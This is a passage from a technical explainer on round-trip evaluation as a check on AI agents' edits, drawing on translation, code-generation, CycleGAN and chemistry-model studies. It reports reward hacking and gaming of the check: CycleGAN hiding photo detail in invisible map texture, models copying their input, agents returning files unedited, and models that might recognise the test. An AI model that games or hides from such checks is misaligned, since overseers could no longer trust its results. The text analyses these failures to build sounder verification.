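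Somers therefore allowed that the scoring might be at fault, and wanted to repeat the experiments with human raters. In a passage that Aiken and Park quote, Van Zaanen and Zwarts (2006) say more firmly that round trips cannot measure a system's quality, even when the test uses several translation systems, which should dilute each system's errors.

### Words that pass through untranslated

Later researchers traced part of the early failure to the statistical translation systems of the time, which usually copied unknown words into the output. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that leaves "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English in the middle of a German sentence. When the sentence is translated back into English, both words match the original exactly. A better system translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie",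 gets "Biotechnology" back, and loses credit even though both translations are right.

To test this explanation, Zhuo and colleagues trained old-style statistical systems and ran them in two ways, copying unknown words or dropping them. They compared the round-trip scores with scores for the outgoing translations, using BLEU for both.

| Translation | Pearson, copying | Pearson, dropping | Kendall, copying | Kendall, dropping |
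|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With copying, the systems with the best round trips had the worst translations, and without it the relationship reversed. Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, depends only on whether the scores put each pair of systems in the right order:

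$$\tau = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{share of pairs in the right order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

It improved for every language pair, but by less. For German to English without copying, a $\tau$ of 0.20 means that only 60% of pairs of systems were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, even though Pearson's correlation was 1.00. This can happen when one system is far worse than the others, because round-trip scores then separate that system from the others but barely order the rest.

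Copying is less of a problem with neural systems, which have replaced the statistical ones. In two comparisons of translation between German and English, the neural system copied about 9% of words, while the statistical one copied 17% to 21%. Most of the neural system's copies were names that should have stayed the same.

An agent that returns a ledger unsplit passes the round-trip check for the same reason as a translation system that leaves words in English. But a tester can't penalise copying in a file edit, because almost every entry in a correctly split ledger is copied from the original, so the tester has to check whether the agent made the requested change.

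Zhuo and colleagues also tried a defence against copying. They had every system translate back the other systems' output as well as its own, and averaged the results. When they added two word-copying systems to comparisons of three to five ordinary ones, this cross-check identified both every time, while the normal round trip, in which each system translates back only its own output, identified neither. Van Zaanen and Zwarts did not succeed when they combined several systems, perhaps because all the systems available in 2006 copied words.

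### Comparing meaning instead of words

Word matching also gives low scores to good translations that come back with different wording. In an example from *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020), a sentence containing "won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back from German with "will not change student behavior immediately" instead. A sentence-level version of BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997, although the meaning had hardly changed.

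Aiken and Park used a human rater instead. A fluent Korean speaker translated ten English passages into Korean, and Google Translate translated the Korean back into English. Google Translate also translated the original passages into Korean and back. A native English speaker then rated both sets of English translations from 0 to 100 for how easy they were to understand.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.91. This is weak evidence because it comes from only ten passages and one rater. The two ratings could differ a lot for the same passage. One passage scored 75 for the one-way translation and 45 after the round trip, while another scored 60 and 80. BLEU scores for the round trips had almost no correlation with the rater's scores for the same texts (−0.07), which supports Somers's suspicion about the scoring.

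Moon and colleagues had much more data, from a 2019 competition in which people rated the output of 11 to 22 translation systems for each of 15 language pairs. They used Google Translate to translate each output back into the source language, then compared the result with the original using several measures, including the embedding-based BERTScore. The table gives the average correlation between the systems' scores and their human ratings.

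| Method | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, comparing the translation with a human one | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Round trip, compared by BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Round trip, compared by BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| YiSi-2, comparing the translation with its source | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Changing the comparator made a large difference, especially for translations out of English. With BERTScore, the round trip also beat YiSi-2, the competition's best overall method that needed no human translation. But BERTScore did poorly on DELEGATE-52, so a measure that works well for sentences may not work for files.

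The correlations behind these averages vary widely between languages. With BERTScore, the correlation was 0.97 for English to Kazakh and 0.07 for English to Chinese. Moon and colleagues suggest that round trips work best when the competing systems differ widely in quality. When they compared only the best systems, the correlations generally fell toward zero or became negative. A tester can therefore put more trust in the 66-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 4o on DELEGATE-52 than in the gap of less than two points between Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4.

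### Round trips with language models

Recent studies have applied the method to general-purpose language models. Skorobogat and colleagues built a benchmark called Lost in Translation, in which models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. To check the scores against outside evidence, they used simpler round trips through one language at a time and counted how many returned texts an AI judge rated at 80 or more out of 100.

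Skorobogat and colleagues compared round-trip scores with independent ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The rank correlation was 0.94. Two popular multilingual benchmarks had much lower correlations with the ratings for the same models: −0.09 for a set of translated mathematics problems and −0.26 for a test of regional knowledge. The researchers argue that such benchmarks mostly measure reasoning and factual recall, not language ability.

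The 0.94 sounds decisive, but it comes from just six model variants. If $d$ is the difference between a variant's two ranks, then for $n$ variants the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35} \quad \text{for } n = 6.$$

Swapping two neighbours makes $\sum d^2 = 2$ and gives a rank correlation of 0.94, so the round trip put 14 of the 15 pairs of variants in the right order. Of the 720 possible orders, 6 are at least this close to the right one, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008.

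That calculation treats the six variants as independent, but they were three models, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The two variants of each model had similar round-trip scores, so the study may effectively have ranked only three models, and a random order of three is right one time in six. Skorobogat and colleagues present the correlations as a sign of direction, not as standalone tests. LMArena users also judge how helpful and well written an answer is, so their votes don't directly measure how faithful a translation is.

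The researchers tried to address the older criticisms with 60 more sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and awkward grammar. Models ranked almost the same on these sentences as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. But both rankings came from round trips, so they would agree even if both missed the same errors.

Their reading of the translations is more informative. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, stronger models often kept the awkwardness when translating back, because they had been instructed to translate faithfully. This is encouraging, since a return step that corrects mistakes would hide them. Moon and colleagues had suspected some of their return systems of doing this, for example by restoring "Kim Jong Un" after the forward translation had shortened it to "Kim". However, a model that preserves clumsy wording might still fill in a missing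 name.

*M-GATE* (2026) includes a larger test, covering 82 configurations of 53 models released up to June 2026. Each model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages, then translates them back in separate requests. Three small AI models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. On a sample of 300 round trips, their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional annotators. The three models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did with one another.

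This validates the AI judges' comparisons but not the round trip itself, because the annotators also compared English with English and did not assess the translation in between. As evidence that round-trip quality follows one-way quality, *M-GATE* cites Aiken and Park's study of ten passages and Skorobogat and colleagues' tests of six variants.

Its developers acknowledge that they can't rule out luck or errors that cancel out, and that they can't tell which direction a problem came from because the same model does both steps. They also can't separate a model's ability from the difficulty of a language pair. *SemMT* notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural. When translating a correct Chinese translation back, the model may therefore have to guess whether the original mentioned one invoice or several.

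Four strong models all scored high on *M-GATE*'s full set of sentences, between 4.33 and 4.51, which leaves little room to tell them apart. When the developers tried 133 new sentences in search of harder ones, numbers, dates and idioms mostly came back intact, but the models still lost information about who had done what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" might come back saying only that somebody had dismissed the concerns. In a set of meeting minutes, the same loss could remove the name of the person who approved a payment.

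### Describing code and writing it again

Code offers a better direct measure for comparison than translation does, because researchers can run the result. Allamanis and colleagues had a model write three descriptions of each piece of code, then write one new version from each description. They ran the program's existing tests on the new versions, and the round-trip score is the share that passed all the tests. To check whether the score was meaningful, they compared it with a standard measure of how often the same model writes working code from a human programmer's description.

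The table shows their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The last column shows how often each model restored the code when the description was only "TODO: Implement".

| Model | Code from human descriptions | Round trip | Return step without a real description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
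| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

The correlation between the standard score and the round-trip score was 0.96. It was also 0.96 on ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks. The round trip put 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order on HumanEval and 19 on ARCADE. (The study gives rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.81 and calls them Spearman's, but they are the Kendall values for its table. Spearman's would be 0.96 and 0.93.)

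On HumanEval, only one pair of models, Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S*, was in the wrong order. Their round-trip scores differed by 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.1 points across repeated runs.

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a high correlation might only reflect model size. Allamanis and colleagues respond that the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters, yet round-trip scores still ranked them correctly. The argument is reasonable, but three models are too few to settle the question.

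The same study includes a version for code editing, which is closer to delegated work. A model receives code from before and after a change and describes the change. It then has to make the change again using only the old code and its own description. Allamanis and colleagues note that code editing has no well-established benchmark, so this version lacks a standard score like the one that supported their results on writing code.

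### Which half of the trip the score reflects

Some of the best results come from comparing round-trip scores with direct measures of the return step. Aiken and Park's one-way ratings were for translation from Korean into English, the second half of their round trip. In the code study, the standard score measures how well a model writes code from a description, also the second half. Neither study directly measured the output of the first half (the translation into Korean or the model's description of the code), which is what a user keeps in a file edit.

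In the HumanEval table, Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* had almost the same round-trip score. But Gemini Nano 2 restored 15.2% of the code without a real description, so its own descriptions added only 3.7 points, compared with 9.8 points for PaLM 2-S*. A tester who saw only the round-trip scores would think the two models described code equally well.

Zhuo and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two halves of a round trip. They wanted to predict how well five systems would do on ten language pairs in a translation competition. To assess English-to-German translation, they could start with an English text, so that the translation into German came first, or with a German text, so that it came second.

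| Translation the researchers wanted to assess | Correlation when it came first | Correlation when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| English to Czech | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| English to German | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Average of all ten | 0.58 | 0.86 |

Part of this difference comes from the method itself. When English-to-German translation is the last step, the round trip and the direct measure both compare German output with the same German text. When it is the first step, the comparator doesn't receive the German output at all. A round-trip check on a file edit is always of this second, less reliable kind, because the comparator receives the restored ledger but not the category files.

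Moon and colleagues used Google Translate for every return trip, so differences between the competing systems' scores had to come from their outgoing translations. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues had each model undo its own edits, so a model could rank low because it was bad at undoing them. A tester who mainly cares about the forward edits could have one model undo every model's edits.

Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps because they worried that a model that writes good code would score badly if another model gave it a poor description. This is a sound reason to use one model when measuring the return step, but a much weaker one when measuring the descriptions.

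A shared return system still has to be good enough. When Moon and colleagues tried eight on the English-to-German translations, six gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with BERTScore, and the two weakest gave 0.86 and 0.79. Beyond a certain quality, a better translator made no difference. Google Translate translated best of the eight but was no better at revealing errors than Microsoft's or Amazon's system.

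### Ranking systems and finding one fault

Averaging over many outputs makes it easier to put systems in the right order. Suppose that agent A's edited files deserve a score of 90 and agent B's deserve 85. The round trip adds a random error to each file's score, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the tester compares the average scores from $n$ files per agent, the chance of ranking A above B is

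$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(90 - 85)\sqrt{n}}{20\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. With one file from each agent, the tester gets the order right 57% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. With 310 files from each, the chance is 99.9%. The check is equally noisy in both cases, but the errors mostly cancel out in the average. A treasurer with one ledger has nothing to average.

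Averaging does not remove an error that consistently favours one system. Word copying was such an error, so more test sentences would only have made testers more confident in the wrong answer. Masked errors could bias a ranking of agents in the same way if one agent mostly misfiles entries and another mostly drops them, because merging by date hides misfiled entries but not missing ones.

The published results show the same gap between averages and single outputs. The next table converts the rank correlations into the share of pairs that round-trip scores put in the right order. Random guessing would get 50% right.

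| Study | What the round trip put in order | Direct measure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allamanis and colleagues | Seven models | Tests on code written from human descriptions | 95% and 90% |
| Skorobogat and colleagues | Six model variants | Votes by chatbot users | 93% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Five translation systems | Similarity to human translations | 74% |
| Moon and colleagues | Two translations of one sentence | Human ratings | 56% into English, 63% out of English |
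| Zhuo and colleagues | Translations of single sentences | Human ratings | 58% and 63% |

The 74% figure applies to round trips that start with the translation being assessed, just as a check on a file edit starts with the edit being assessed. Somers also tested whole systems and whole texts, so those failures are weak evidence about single sentences. Aiken and Park's study falls between these two cases because it compared ten separate passages from a single system.

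The results for single sentences were low on average and also varied by language. The method that Moon and colleagues preferred put 46% of pairs in the right order for German to English, slightly worse than chance, and 79% for English to Kazakh. Someone checking one translation would not know in advance which of these cases was closer to theirs.

Single sentences are hard for every automatic method to score. Even with a human translation to compare against, a version of BLEU for single sentences picked the translation people rated higher in only 61% of pairs into English and 68% out of English. Some of these apparent failures may come from the human ratings, since people disagree about which of two decent translations is better. Spotting a missing ledger entry should be easier than choosing between two translations of similar quality. The translation figures are therefore a reason for caution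 about single outputs, but they don't estimate how often a check on a file would fail.

Ranking two outputs is also a different task from catching serious faults. The study of Pali texts comes closer to what a user needs, because it counted major errors in individual passages. Its flags caught 67% of those errors, while flagging the same number of passages at random would have caught about 20%. Such flags would help someone with limited time decide what to read first.

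Zhuo and colleagues found that a direct check was more accurate than the round trip on single sentences. The direct check was COMET-QE-DA, a model that estimates a translation's quality without a human translation for comparison. It ordered 66% of pairs correctly for Chinese to English and 71% for English to German, compared with 58% and 63% for the round trip. Combining the two methods raised the figures to 67% and 72%.

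## What happens when systems are trained to pass the round trip

When developers train a system to raise its round-trip score, the score can rise without the edited file improving. The clearest early evidence comes from systems that convert images from one type to another.

### How CycleGAN works

CycleGAN learns such conversions without matched pairs of images. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* because matched pairs are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. For example, a horse can't be photographed as a zebra, but separate sets of horse and zebra photographs are easy to collect.

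Developers train one network, $F$, to convert images from the first set, $X$, to the second set, $Y$, and another, $B$, to convert them back. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell converted images from real ones, and $F$ and $B$ incur a penalty when the discriminators succeed. This makes the converted images look realistic, but it doesn't ensure that the zebra appears where the horse stood in the original image. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could match horse images to zebra images in any random order and still produce a realistic set.

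They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises both networks when an image fails to return to its starting point:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}(F, B) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert B(F(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert F(B(y)) - y \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and the double bars are the sum of absolute differences between pixel values. The first term covers trips that start in $X$, and the second covers trips that start in $Y$. The full loss adds the discriminators' penalties to $\lambda L_{\text{cyc}}$, and Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10.

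Results got worse without the cycle-consistency loss, and a cycle in only one direction was not enough. But no part of the full loss measures whether $F(x)$ is the right counterpart of $x$. It measures only whether $F(x)$ looks realistic and whether $B(F(x))$ matches $x$, so a wrong but realistic conversion is not penalized if the return network reverses it.

### Invisible detail in the maps

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave it a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but when the return network rebuilt the photograph from that map, the dots came back in the same pattern. Much the same happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

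The return network's only input was the map, so the map had to contain the dots in some form. When the researchers amplified the contrast, they found a fine texture in areas that had looked blank, which was absent from a real map amplified in the same way.

To find out whether the return network was using this texture, they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed:

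$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\lVert B(F(x) + z) - B(F(x)) \rVert_1.$$

Noise of three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, brought $V$ close to its maximum. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine texture, not in the visible streets and parks. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction.

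In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a grassy area of the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both sets of changes to the original map, the return network produced a photograph with both trees. The faint texture was therefore a systematic code that the return network could decode, at least for small changes to the same photograph.

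The two networks had developed this code together. The researchers found that an invisible change to almost any map could make the return network produce any photograph they chose. The change needed became smaller as training went on. The return network became more sensitive to faint signals while the forward network learned to produce them.

What Chu and colleagues call the model learning to "cheat" can be explained without intent. A map leaves out roof colours and most trees, so many different photographs fit the same map, and no return network could restore the missing details from the visible map alone. The loss penalised both networks for every missing detail, and training produced networks that carried those details through.

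The cycle loss was intended to measure how well the map represented the photograph. It failed to do so in this experiment, because a low loss meant only that the image file contained enough data to rebuild the photograph, including data that no map reader could see.

Under DELEGATE-52's design rules, turning a photograph into a map would count as a reversible edit only if the agent kept a record of what it left out. CycleGAN in effect made such a record but mixed it into the map. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the network an extra image channel for the missing information, much as DELEGATE-52 gives agents a separate file for the original order of a document's sections. They left testing this to future work.

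A tester could adapt the noise test to files. For a split ledger, a short program could read the transactions from the category files and rewrite them in a standard layout, and the agent would run the inverse edit on these clean copies. If the score fell sharply, the restoration had depended on something other than the transactions. The tester would then need to check whether that was a hidden copy or something legitimate, such as a note about the original order. This test wouldn't reveal a hotel charge misfiled under food, because the program would copy the charge into the clean food file.

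### What it takes to pin down the right conversion

Hidden detail is a problem when the second type of image holds less information than the first, but a wrong conversion can have a low cycle loss even when both types hold the same amount. Moriakov and colleagues, whose proof covers distortions that cancel on the way back, also tested whether training produces them. They trained CycleGAN to convert handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection, where the natural solution is to leave every digit unchanged. The networks instead tended to swap digits, for example turning each 2 into a 6 and each 6 into a 2.

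In a second experiment, the researchers trained CycleGAN to convert between two kinds of brain scan, then flipped the converted scans left to right. The flipped scans were plainly wrong, but the test loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. Measured against the patients' real scans, accuracy in one direction of conversion fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, which means the squared error became about seven times as large.

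One possible remedy is an identity loss, which penalises the networks for changing an image too much. Adding it made the flipped scans score much worse than the unflipped ones, but improved the accuracy of the unflipped scans by at most 0.9 decibels. The penalty also has to be weak when the two types of image are very different, because converting between them requires large changes. It would suit file edits even less, since penalising changes to the ledger would reward an agent for leaving it unsplit.

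Labels help more. Shrestha and Fu proved in 2024 that a conversion can be uniquely determined if the developer divides both collections into matching groups and requires each converted group, as a whole, to match its counterpart. With labelled digits, for instance, the converted 2s must look like the real 2s, which rules out swapping them with 6s. Two suitable groups can be enough, according to *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025). But every image needs a label.

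Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, replaced the labels with one correctly matched pair. To see why one pair can be enough, suppose a ledger's payments follow a bell curve centred on $100, and a system has to convert them to euros at 0.92. A faulty system could first mirror every amount around $100, so that $80 becomes $120 and $120 becomes $80. The converted amounts would have the right distribution, and the return step could undo the mirroring. But if the developer knows that $80 should become €73.60, the faulty system's €110.40 reveals the error. Any payment would work as the known example except one of exactly $100, which mirroring leaves unchanged.

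Images have many more features than a list of payments, and so many more possible distortions. The theorem therefore also needs the right conversion to be sparse, with each feature of the input affecting only some features of the output. More exactly, for every input feature there must be a group of output features that have that input, and no other, in common. The method then looks for the conversion with the fewest such connections:

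$$\min_F \; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_F(x) \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x) \sim Y, \quad F(x^*) = y^*, \quad F \text{ invertible}.$$

The matrix $J_F(x)$ shows how strongly each output feature responds to each input feature, and the double bars count its non-zero entries. $F(x) \sim Y$ means that the converted images have the same distribution as the real ones, and $(x^*, y^*)$ is the known pair. Sparsity rules out every distortion except reordering features or altering each one separately. Matching the distributions leaves only a limited number of these distortions, and a randomly drawn pair rules out those that remain with probability one. Shrestha and colleagues found that, with real data, up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

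The proof assumes that an exact inverse exists, so it doesn't cover photographs and maps. It also concerns smooth conversions that follow one rule throughout. An agent that splits a ledger can file 288 entries correctly and 12 at random, and one correct example would provide no information about those 12. A small amount of outside information still helps with agent work, because one correct conversion can expose a consistent mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate, that no number of round trips would reveal.

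### Round-trip rewards for language models

Language researchers trained models on round trips before CycleGAN. One example is dual learning, a 2016 translation method for which Laban and colleagues cite He and colleagues. Recent versions use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely.

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Aji, 2026) applies round-trip training to languages with few existing translations. The model translates each sentence $K$ times and then translates each result back $K$ times, producing $K^2$ returned sentences. The reward depends on how many short runs of characters and words a returned sentence shares with the original. If this were the only reward, a model that left the sentence untranslated would get the maximum score.

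Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on language models for chemistry and compared the intermediate results with reference answers. They avoid generating a return text at all. A frozen copy of the model calculates how probable the original $s$ would be, given the output $t$, and the reward is

$$r(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, t) + \alpha\, v(t).$$

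$L$ is the length of the original in tokens, and $v(t)$ is 1 if the output's format is valid and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose $\alpha$ so that a valid output always scores higher than an invalid one. For example, if the lowest average log-probability in early training is −6, they set $\alpha$ to 6, so a valid output scores at least 0 and an invalid one at most 0.

In one experiment, two models learned to describe molecules in words without any human-written examples. The table gives the share of molecules each model could rebuild exactly from its own description, and how similar its descriptions were to reference ones, measured by BLEU.

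| Model | Molecules rebuilt, before | Molecules rebuilt, after | Description score, before | Description score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM | 17.0% | 23.9% | 0.244 | 0.380 |
| LlaSMol | 4.1% | 10.5% | 0.275 | 0.290 |

This is evidence that training on the round trip can improve the intermediate result. But the two models gained almost the same number of points on the round trip, while ChemDFM's descriptions improved about nine times as much as LlaSMol's. A developer who saw only the rebuilt molecules would conclude that training had helped both models about equally.

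The reward favours descriptions that single out one molecule, and this can lead a model to invent details. An invented detail barely lowers the reward if the rest of the description is enough to identify the molecule. Before training, ChemDFM described one molecule only as a triglyceride, a type of fat. After one round, it correctly named the acid in the molecule but also gave the molecule a role in the metabolism of a particular bacterium, which the reference description does not mention. After a second round, it no longer mentioned the bacterium but still called the molecule a metabolite.

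Kong and colleagues also trained models to work out which ingredients could produce a given chemical (retrosynthesis). After training without labelled examples, ChemDFM's exact-match rate fell from 17.1% to 15.1% and LlaSMol's from 35.2% to 34.4%. The researchers suspect that LlaSMol had already learned from some of the same data. Exact matching can also mark valid answers wrong, since a chemical often has several valid sets of ingredients.

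### Copying the input

The format check mattered a great deal for retrosynthesis. In a version of the experiment that also used labelled examples, ChemDFM gave the exact reference answer 31.1% of the time before round-trip training. Training raised this to 32.3% with the format check and lowered it to 15.7% without it. The researchers traced the drop to the model repeating its input. If the model gives the finished chemical as its own ingredient, the return step has almost nothing left to predict. Allamanis and colleagues had warned that training on a round-trip score could teach a model to copy code in this way.

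Removing the check made almost no difference to two other tasks, generating molecules from descriptions (55.3% with it and 55.0% without) and predicting the product of a reaction (60.1% and 59.7%). When one side of the trip is a molecule and the other is English text, a copied input is in the wrong format for the return step, so it gets a low probability. Most file edits lack this protection. For example, splitting a ledger starts and ends with ledger files, so it is closer to retrosynthesis in this respect.

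The format check stops copying by requiring the answer to contain several distinct, valid chemicals. A similar check for a ledger would require several category files. It would catch an agent that returned the ledger unsplit, but not one that put the hotel entry in the food file.

Freezing the return model is another safeguard. In CycleGAN, both networks changed during training, so they could develop a shared code. A frozen return model can't learn a new code, although the forward model may still learn to exploit the return model's existing weaknesses. Kong and colleagues froze the return model mainly to keep the reward stable, and did not test whether freezing prevents hidden codes. They also tried a variant in which the two directions take turns training each other. Several results kept improving, but updating the return model between rounds removes some of the protection that freezing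 provides.

### Rewarding the edit as well as the return

Laban and colleagues describe the same kind of shortcut when they warn about unedited files and stored copies. They propose rewarding a model for both following the instruction and preserving the content, but they have not tested this and give no formula.

The way a developer combines the two rewards can determine whether training favours attempting the task. Suppose one agent returns the four-entry ledger unsplit, which earns 1 for the round trip and 0 for following the instruction. Another splits it properly but loses the laptop charger entry, which earns 0.75 and 1. If the round trip counts for 90% of a weighted average, the unsplit ledger gets 0.90 and the real attempt gets 0.775, so training would favour doing nothing. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 and 0.75, which puts the real attempt ahead.

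Multiplying the two rewards still requires a good measure of instruction-following. The AI judge from DELEGATE-52 checked only whether the agent attempted the edit, so an agent that put the hotel in the food file would get full marks from both the judge and the round trip. Training could then reinforce the misfiling. To prevent this, the second reward has to measure whether the edited file is correct, a check the round trip was meant to avoid.

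### Untrained, trained and test-aware models

Models not trained on the round-trip check mostly seem to do the work they are given. Laban and colleagues tested models on DELEGATE-52 as their developers had released them, and the models rarely took shortcuts. When such a model passes, unfinished edits and masked errors are more likely problems than gaming. However, a tester may not know how a developer trained a model. DELEGATE-52 is public, so a later model with a high score may have been trained on the same edits.

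The evidence on training models to pass the check is mixed. Training improved descriptions of molecules, but it also produced invisible codes, swapped digits and copied inputs. None of these experiments trained an agent to edit documents, so nobody knows how often such an agent would take similar shortcuts. The retrosynthesis result is the most relevant warning, because it came from a language model whose input and output had the same format. A developer who trains on round trips should therefore judge the result by another measure, as Kong and colleagues did with their reference answers.

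A model might also detect the check without having trained on it, for example from an instruction to keep a record. Neither the chemistry experiments nor DELEGATE-52 tested how a model behaves once it has detected the check.

Researchers could test whether expecting the undo changes how a model edits by giving it the same forward edits with and without a sentence announcing the undo, then having people compare the edited files. If the announcement raised the reconstruction scores but made the edited files worse, the check would be unreliable for any model that could recognize it. Until someone runs this experiment, the low rate of shortcuts in DELEGATE-52 is weak evidence about models that can recognize a round-trip test.

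## Checks on live work and actions that cannot be undone

In live work, someone is waiting for the edited file, so the check has to run alongside the job without changing the delivered version. For the ledger split by category, the tester would take these steps.

1. Before the agent starts, save the original ledger somewhere the agent can't open.
2. When the agent delivers the category files, copy them into an empty folder and record a fingerprint of each one (a short code calculated from its contents).
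3. Give a fresh session the copies and the inverse edit, and let it merge them into one ledger.
4. Compare the restored ledger with the saved original.
5. Recalculate the fingerprints of the delivered files to confirm that they still match the copies.

The last step is needed because a colleague or the agent may change the files while the check runs, and a pass applies only to the version the tester copied. Nothing from the inverse session should replace a delivered file, even after a failed check, because the merge may have caused the fault.

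Unlike the edits in a relay, live edits pile up. If the agent converts the ledger to euros and then splits it, the inverse session has to merge the files first and convert the amounts back second:

$$(\sigma_2 \circ \sigma_1)^{-1} = \sigma_1^{-1} \circ \sigma_2^{-1}.$$

Long stretches of edits are hard to check this way. If each return step has a 5% chance of a mistake, as in the earlier example of 1,000 edits, undoing ten edits will introduce at least one mistake in about 40% of jobs, even when the agent's work was sound. A single edit with no exact inverse also prevents the tester from checking any stretch that contains it. The tester can avoid both problems by saving a copy before each large edit and checking only the work since that copy.

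### When to run it

A risky edit should get its own check. Going by the DELEGATE-52 results, the risk is higher when the file is long or one instruction combines several operations. Checks at regular intervals, such as every ten edits, also cover edits that nobody thought were risky. If such a check catches a fault, the last good copy is at most ten edits old, which limits how much the agent has to redo.

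The most valuable time to check is just before hand-over. A failed check requires only some rework if the treasurer hasn't sent out the budgets yet, but after that the budget managers may already have spent money based on a wrong total.

### Rebuilding and restoring

Version control software keeps old versions of files so that people can return to them. Reverting the ledger there, or loading a backup, gives back a perfect original, but this is no evidence about the edit. Let $R$ be the act of restoring a saved version and $B$ the inverse edit. For any edited file $t$,

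$$R(t) = s, \qquad \text{whereas } B(t) \text{ depends on } t.$$

The agent could have deleted every travel expense, or delivered an empty folder, and the revert would still score 1.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared restoring a saved version with having a model write the undo. They changed the written instructions of an agent that served simulated airline customers, then put the saved instructions back. The agent got the same result as before on 95% of the test tasks, which is also how often two runs of the unchanged agent agreed. They then had a model write the undo without seeing the old instructions. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of a second set of tasks, on which two runs of the unchanged agent agreed 98% of the time. The three attempts were close rewrites of one another, so they are evidence about only one kind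 of undo.

A saved copy is clearly better for recovery than an inverse session, which is less reliable. But only the inverse session can test the edit, because its result depends on what the agent delivered. A live job therefore needs both a backup and an inverse session that can't access that backup.

### Keeping the original out of reach

An empty folder does not guarantee that the session has no other route to the original.

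| What the session might find | How it gives away the original | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and deleted-file folders | They hold complete copies | Block access to everything outside the test folder |
| Version history | A hidden folder or a cloud service keeps old versions | Copy the files without their history |
| Tracked changes | The document itself still contains the deleted text | Accept all changes in the copy |
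| Earlier conversation and agent memory | The agent has already read the original | Start a new session with memory turned off |
| Notes, logs and temporary files | They may quote the original or list every change | Copy only the delivered files |

The exception is a record that the forward edit required the agent to keep, such as the list of old section numbers. This record belongs with the copies.

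Many recovery tools for agents deliberately carry information back to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and files from a checkpoint but keeps its memory of previous attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This is sensible for an agent trying to finish a job, but in an inverse session the remembered attempt could include the original ledger.

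*ChronoMem* (2026) might be more useful to a tester. It saves a snapshot of an agent's entire long-term memory every time the memory changes. If the tester loaded a snapshot from before the agent first read the ledger, the inverse session would have the agent's general knowledge of the organisation without the original figures.

### Upgrade, downgrade, upgrade

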